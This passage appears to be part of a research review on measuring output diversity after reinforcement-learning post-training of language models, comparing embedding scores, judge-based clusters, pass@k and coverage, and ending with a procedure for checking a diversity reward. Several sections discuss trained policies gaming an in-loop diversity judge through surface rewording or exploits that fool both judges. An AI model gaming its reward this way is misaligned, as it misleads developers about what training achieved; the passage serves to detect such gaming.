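MoDA, the method with a quality gate, trains on distances from the encoder all-MiniLM, and its main reported result is also an embedding distance. *Forty Shades of Blue* refers readers to an appendix for the encoder behind that result, but the appendix names only all-mpnet, as part of a separate classifier. It is therefore unclear whether that result was measured with the same encoder used in training.

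Another reported score, E-Vendi, estimates the effective number of distinct answers. For ten answers, it runs from 1, when all embeddings are identical, to 10, when they are all at right angles to each other. MoDA raised it from 1.83 to 4.40 on open-ended prompts. E-Vendi is harder than average distance to raise with a few tight clusters, but it also depends on sentence embeddings, so it is not independent evidence.

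MoDA raised the separate classifier's score much less than it raised average distance, partly because the two scales differ. A policy trained on diversity alone, whose answers had almost nothing in common, scored 0.656 on the classifier and 0.993 on distance. If those scores are the maximum on each scale, MoDA achieved 28% of the possible increase on the classifier and 41% on distance.

In some cases, the scores moved in opposite directions:

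| Model and task | Distance, before → after | Classifier, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, NoveltyBench | 0.408 → 0.521 | 0.544 → 0.502 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, proposing scientific hypotheses | 0.207 → 0.324 | 0.469 → 0.410 |

We would expect this if training had increased surface variation, but the classifier could also be wrong, because it learned from another model's labels rather than human ones.

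None of the three scores separates varied answers from irrelevant ones. The policy trained on diversity alone scored highest on all three, even though its accuracy collapsed under the role prompts.

### What each test can miss

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A different encoder | Exploits specific to the training encoder, such as its sticky tokens | Topic drift, rewording and other weaknesses that encoders share |
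| A held-out judge | False splits specific to the in-loop judge | False splits that both judges make |
| Human labels | Disguises that fool models | Exploits too rare to appear in a small sample |
| Pass@k | Variety that comes at the expense of correct answers | Lost approaches on problems the policy already solves |
| Counts of features that no reward mentioned | Narrowing that general diversity scores overlook | Narrowing in features that nobody counted |

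Human labels also have to cover the trained policy's answers, not just ordinary ones.

Measures of diversity can disagree even without gaming. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared embeddings with an entailment test, which checks whether one text implies or contradicts another. Stories from post-trained models had become more alike according to the embeddings, but the same models scored between 1.02 and 1.15 on the entailment test, above the threshold of 1.0 for logically distinct stories. Both results could be right. An entailment test may count two stories with the same plot but different characters as distinct, because neither implies the other.

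### Stories with the same emotional arc

Counting specific features can reveal similarities that the general scores miss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines how the mood of a story rises and falls (its emotional arc) and what type of opening it has. Stories still converged in both after training designed to preserve diversity.

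The paper's preliminary explanation is that the policy exploited preferences hidden in the training signal, and training then amplified them. For example, if readers or a reward model rate hopeful endings slightly higher, those endings can spread while the characters and settings remain varied. This could happen without the policy gaming the diversity measure, as long as the measure didn't penalize sameness in features such as endings.

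*Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes the related criticism that word counts and embedding distances don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. It measures theme, emotion and style instead. A developer should choose such features before looking at the trained policy's stories, since someone who searched enough features would probably find one that had narrowed and another that had broadened.

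### Why pass@k can rise while approaches disappear

Li and colleagues treat pass@k as a measure of diversity. They estimate it from 256 solutions to each problem:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k wrong solutions) / (ways to choose any k solutions)

For a given k, the pass@k estimate depends only on how many of the 256 solutions are correct. A policy that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has the same expected pass@k whether its correct solutions use one approach or five.

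Variety can still raise pass@k indirectly, by helping the policy find a method that works. On HMMT, the hardest of Li and colleagues' four competition sets, DARLING reached 39.2% at pass@128 and GRPO reached 26.7%, a difference of roughly four problems out of 30. The policy may well have needed new approaches to solve those problems, but one working approach to each would have been enough to produce the gain.

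Average pass@32 can rise while average coverage falls. Suppose training raises a policy's success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 3%, always with the same approach. Pass@32 on that problem rises from 28% to 62%. On an easy problem, where pass@32 is already close to 100%, the same training shifts the correct solutions from a 60–40 split between two approaches to a 98–2 split. Coverage among 16 correct solutions then falls from 2.00 to 1.28.

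Lee and colleagues measured pass@32 on OlympiadBench, but they measured coverage on 150 MATH problems that every 3B policy could solve in at least 16 of 64 attempts. A policy that is right a quarter of the time has a pass@32 of 99.99%, so pass@32 could hardly have changed on those problems. Over three seeds, the policy trained on word overlap averaged 1.3 points higher than GRPO on pass@32, with slightly lower coverage.

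A similar effect occurs in open-ended writing. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* measures diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Models tuned on human preferences scored higher than models without that tuning. They produced more good outputs, but the good outputs did not vary more. Testing whether good answers have become more varied requires comparing equal numbers of them, as cov@16 does.

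### Two judge-based rewards with opposite results

This helps explain why *Rewarding the Rare* and Lee and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about rewarding a judge's clusters.

| | *Rewarding the Rare* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the count of approaches | Qwen2.5-7B, already tuned to follow instructions | Qwen2.5-3B base model |
| In-loop judge | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
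| Solutions the judge sorts | All eight rollouts | Correct rollouts only |
| How rarity affects training | Multiplies the advantage | Adds a bonus to the reward |
| Problems used for the count | 20 from the AIME | 150 from MATH |
| What the researchers count | Known human methods found in 32 attempts | Expected approaches among 16 correct solutions |
| Comparison | Starting model | Starting model and GRPO |
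| Result | More on 4 problems, equal on 16 | Fewer than both |

Differences between the starting models may explain part of the conflict. Instruction tuning often reduces variety, so the 7B model may have had less variety to lose than Lee and colleagues' base model. Hu and colleagues also didn't count the approaches used by a policy trained with plain GRPO, so we can't tell from their check how much variety the reward preserved compared with plain GRPO.

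The 16 ties are weak evidence that the policy kept its approaches. The untrained model's pass@k on AIME problems averaged only 13% over budgets of up to 64 attempts. If the 20 problems were typical, it would have solved two or three of them in 32 attempts, and many of the ties could be problems that neither model solved. Hu and colleagues may have chosen easier problems, but they don't report how many correct solutions each model produced.

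Their count has one advantage over a judge's clusters. A reworded solution still matches the same human method, so rewording shouldn't raise the score if the matching is careful. But a valid method missing from the human list would earn no credit.

Hu and colleagues also report that the policy's entropy, the unpredictability of its next token, stayed higher with their reward than with GRPO. Higher entropy can't prove that the gain in diversity is real, because varied wording raises entropy too. They make the same point when they criticize methods that reward token-level randomness.

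Lee and colleagues' count is better suited to measuring variety among correct answers, but its 150 problems come from the MATH training set, which also supplied the policies' training problems. Lee and colleagues don't say whether the two sets overlap, and narrowing could be stronger on problems the policy has practiced. Neither team reports how often the judge in its training loop agreed with people.

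The two results can both be true. A policy could find rare methods on a few hard problems while using fewer approaches on problems it already solves. Neither team tested this, which would require training the same model with both rewards and with plain GRPO, then comparing equal numbers of correct solutions.

### Do more approaches make repeated sampling more useful?

A policy can become more accurate while using fewer approaches, which raises the question of whether coverage matters. Lee and colleagues examined this without training a policy by comparing equal-sized sets of solutions that covered different numbers of approaches. They took 469 MATH problems that had passed their filter for multiple approaches, had GPT-5.2 write plans for them, and prompted three models to follow each plan. They chose the plans for each set at random, so a single solution was equally likely to be correct regardless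 of how many approaches its set covered.

The table compares sets of 16 solutions that cover one approach with sets that cover four. In the "best of 16" column, a separate model scores the solutions and selects one.

| Model | Majority vote (%) | Best of 16 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 → 64.9 | 67.0 → 72.7 | 81.7 → 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0 → 57.4 | 46.5 → 54.9 | 69.3 → 77.0 |
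| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 → 71.6 | 72.6 → 78.8 | 83.9 → 89.2 |

All of these gains were statistically significant, but they were smaller when GPT-4o-mini devised its own approaches. Its majority vote improved by 2.4 points instead of 6.4, and the improvement in the best of 16 was no longer significant.

The filter also limits how widely the result applies. Nearly half of OlympiadBench problems passed it, but only 9 of 1,319 GSM8K problems did. DQO's gains over ten attempts on GSM8K are therefore unlikely to reflect many new approaches.

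The test also probably overstates what a policy loses by narrowing to one approach, because the one-approach sets used an approach chosen at random, while training for correctness tends to favor approaches that work. Suppose a model succeeds half the time with one approach and never with another. Four attempts with a randomly chosen approach include a correct answer 47% of the time on average, and two attempts with each approach do so 75% of the time. If the policy has learned to use only the better approach, four attempts include a correct answer 94% of the time.

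### A procedure for checking a diversity reward

Before training, the developer should decide which differences count and sample answers from the starting model. For each prompt, the record should include:

- the success rate or quality score
- the in-loop diversity score
- a held-out judge's count of approaches among a fixed number of good answers
- surface features such as length, language, headings and text after the final answer
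- any other features chosen for later comparison, such as a story's type of opening

The developer should also train a control policy with plain GRPO on the same prompts, because ordinary training changes these figures too.

The held-out judge should come from a different model family and should not have supplied labels for the reward's classifier. The developer should also reserve some prompts, a different encoder and a budget for human labels. If people label 100 pairs from before training and 100 from after, a fall in the in-loop judge's agreement with them from 85% to 70% would be statistically significant about three times in four. Model-based checks are cheap enough to repeat during training. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 per policy to have GPT-5.2 cluster up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems.

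The main warning sign is that the in-loop score rises more, relative to the held-out score, than it does in the control run. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the in-loop judge counted 0.27 fewer approaches than the held-out judge, GPT-5.2, for the starting model. It counted 0.08 fewer for the GRPO control and 0.23 more for the policy trained with the *Sqrt* reward. The gap therefore moved by 0.19 under GRPO and 0.50 under *Sqrt*, which leaves 0.31 that the control doesn't explain.

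| In-loop diversity, compared with the control | Held-out diversity, compared with the control | Quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher or equal | Lower | Any | Gaming of the in-loop measure |
| Equal | Equal | Steady | A reward too weak to have an effect |
| Higher | Higher | Falls | Topic drift or incoherent answers |
| Higher | Higher | Steady | Real variety, or an exploit that fools both measures |

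Human labels can test these explanations. The developer should collect pairs that the in-loop judge separates and the held-out judge merges, drawn from the starting model, the control and the trained policy. People should then judge the pairs without knowing which model wrote them. For each model:

detected false splits = share of all pairs in dispute × share of disputed pairs that people consider the same

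If this figure rises more for the trained policy than for the control, the policy is probably gaming the in-loop judge. But if people usually consider the pairs the judges disagree on different, the held-out judge is missing real variety. People should also label some pairs that both judges rate as different, because an exploit that works on both judges leaves no gap between their scores.
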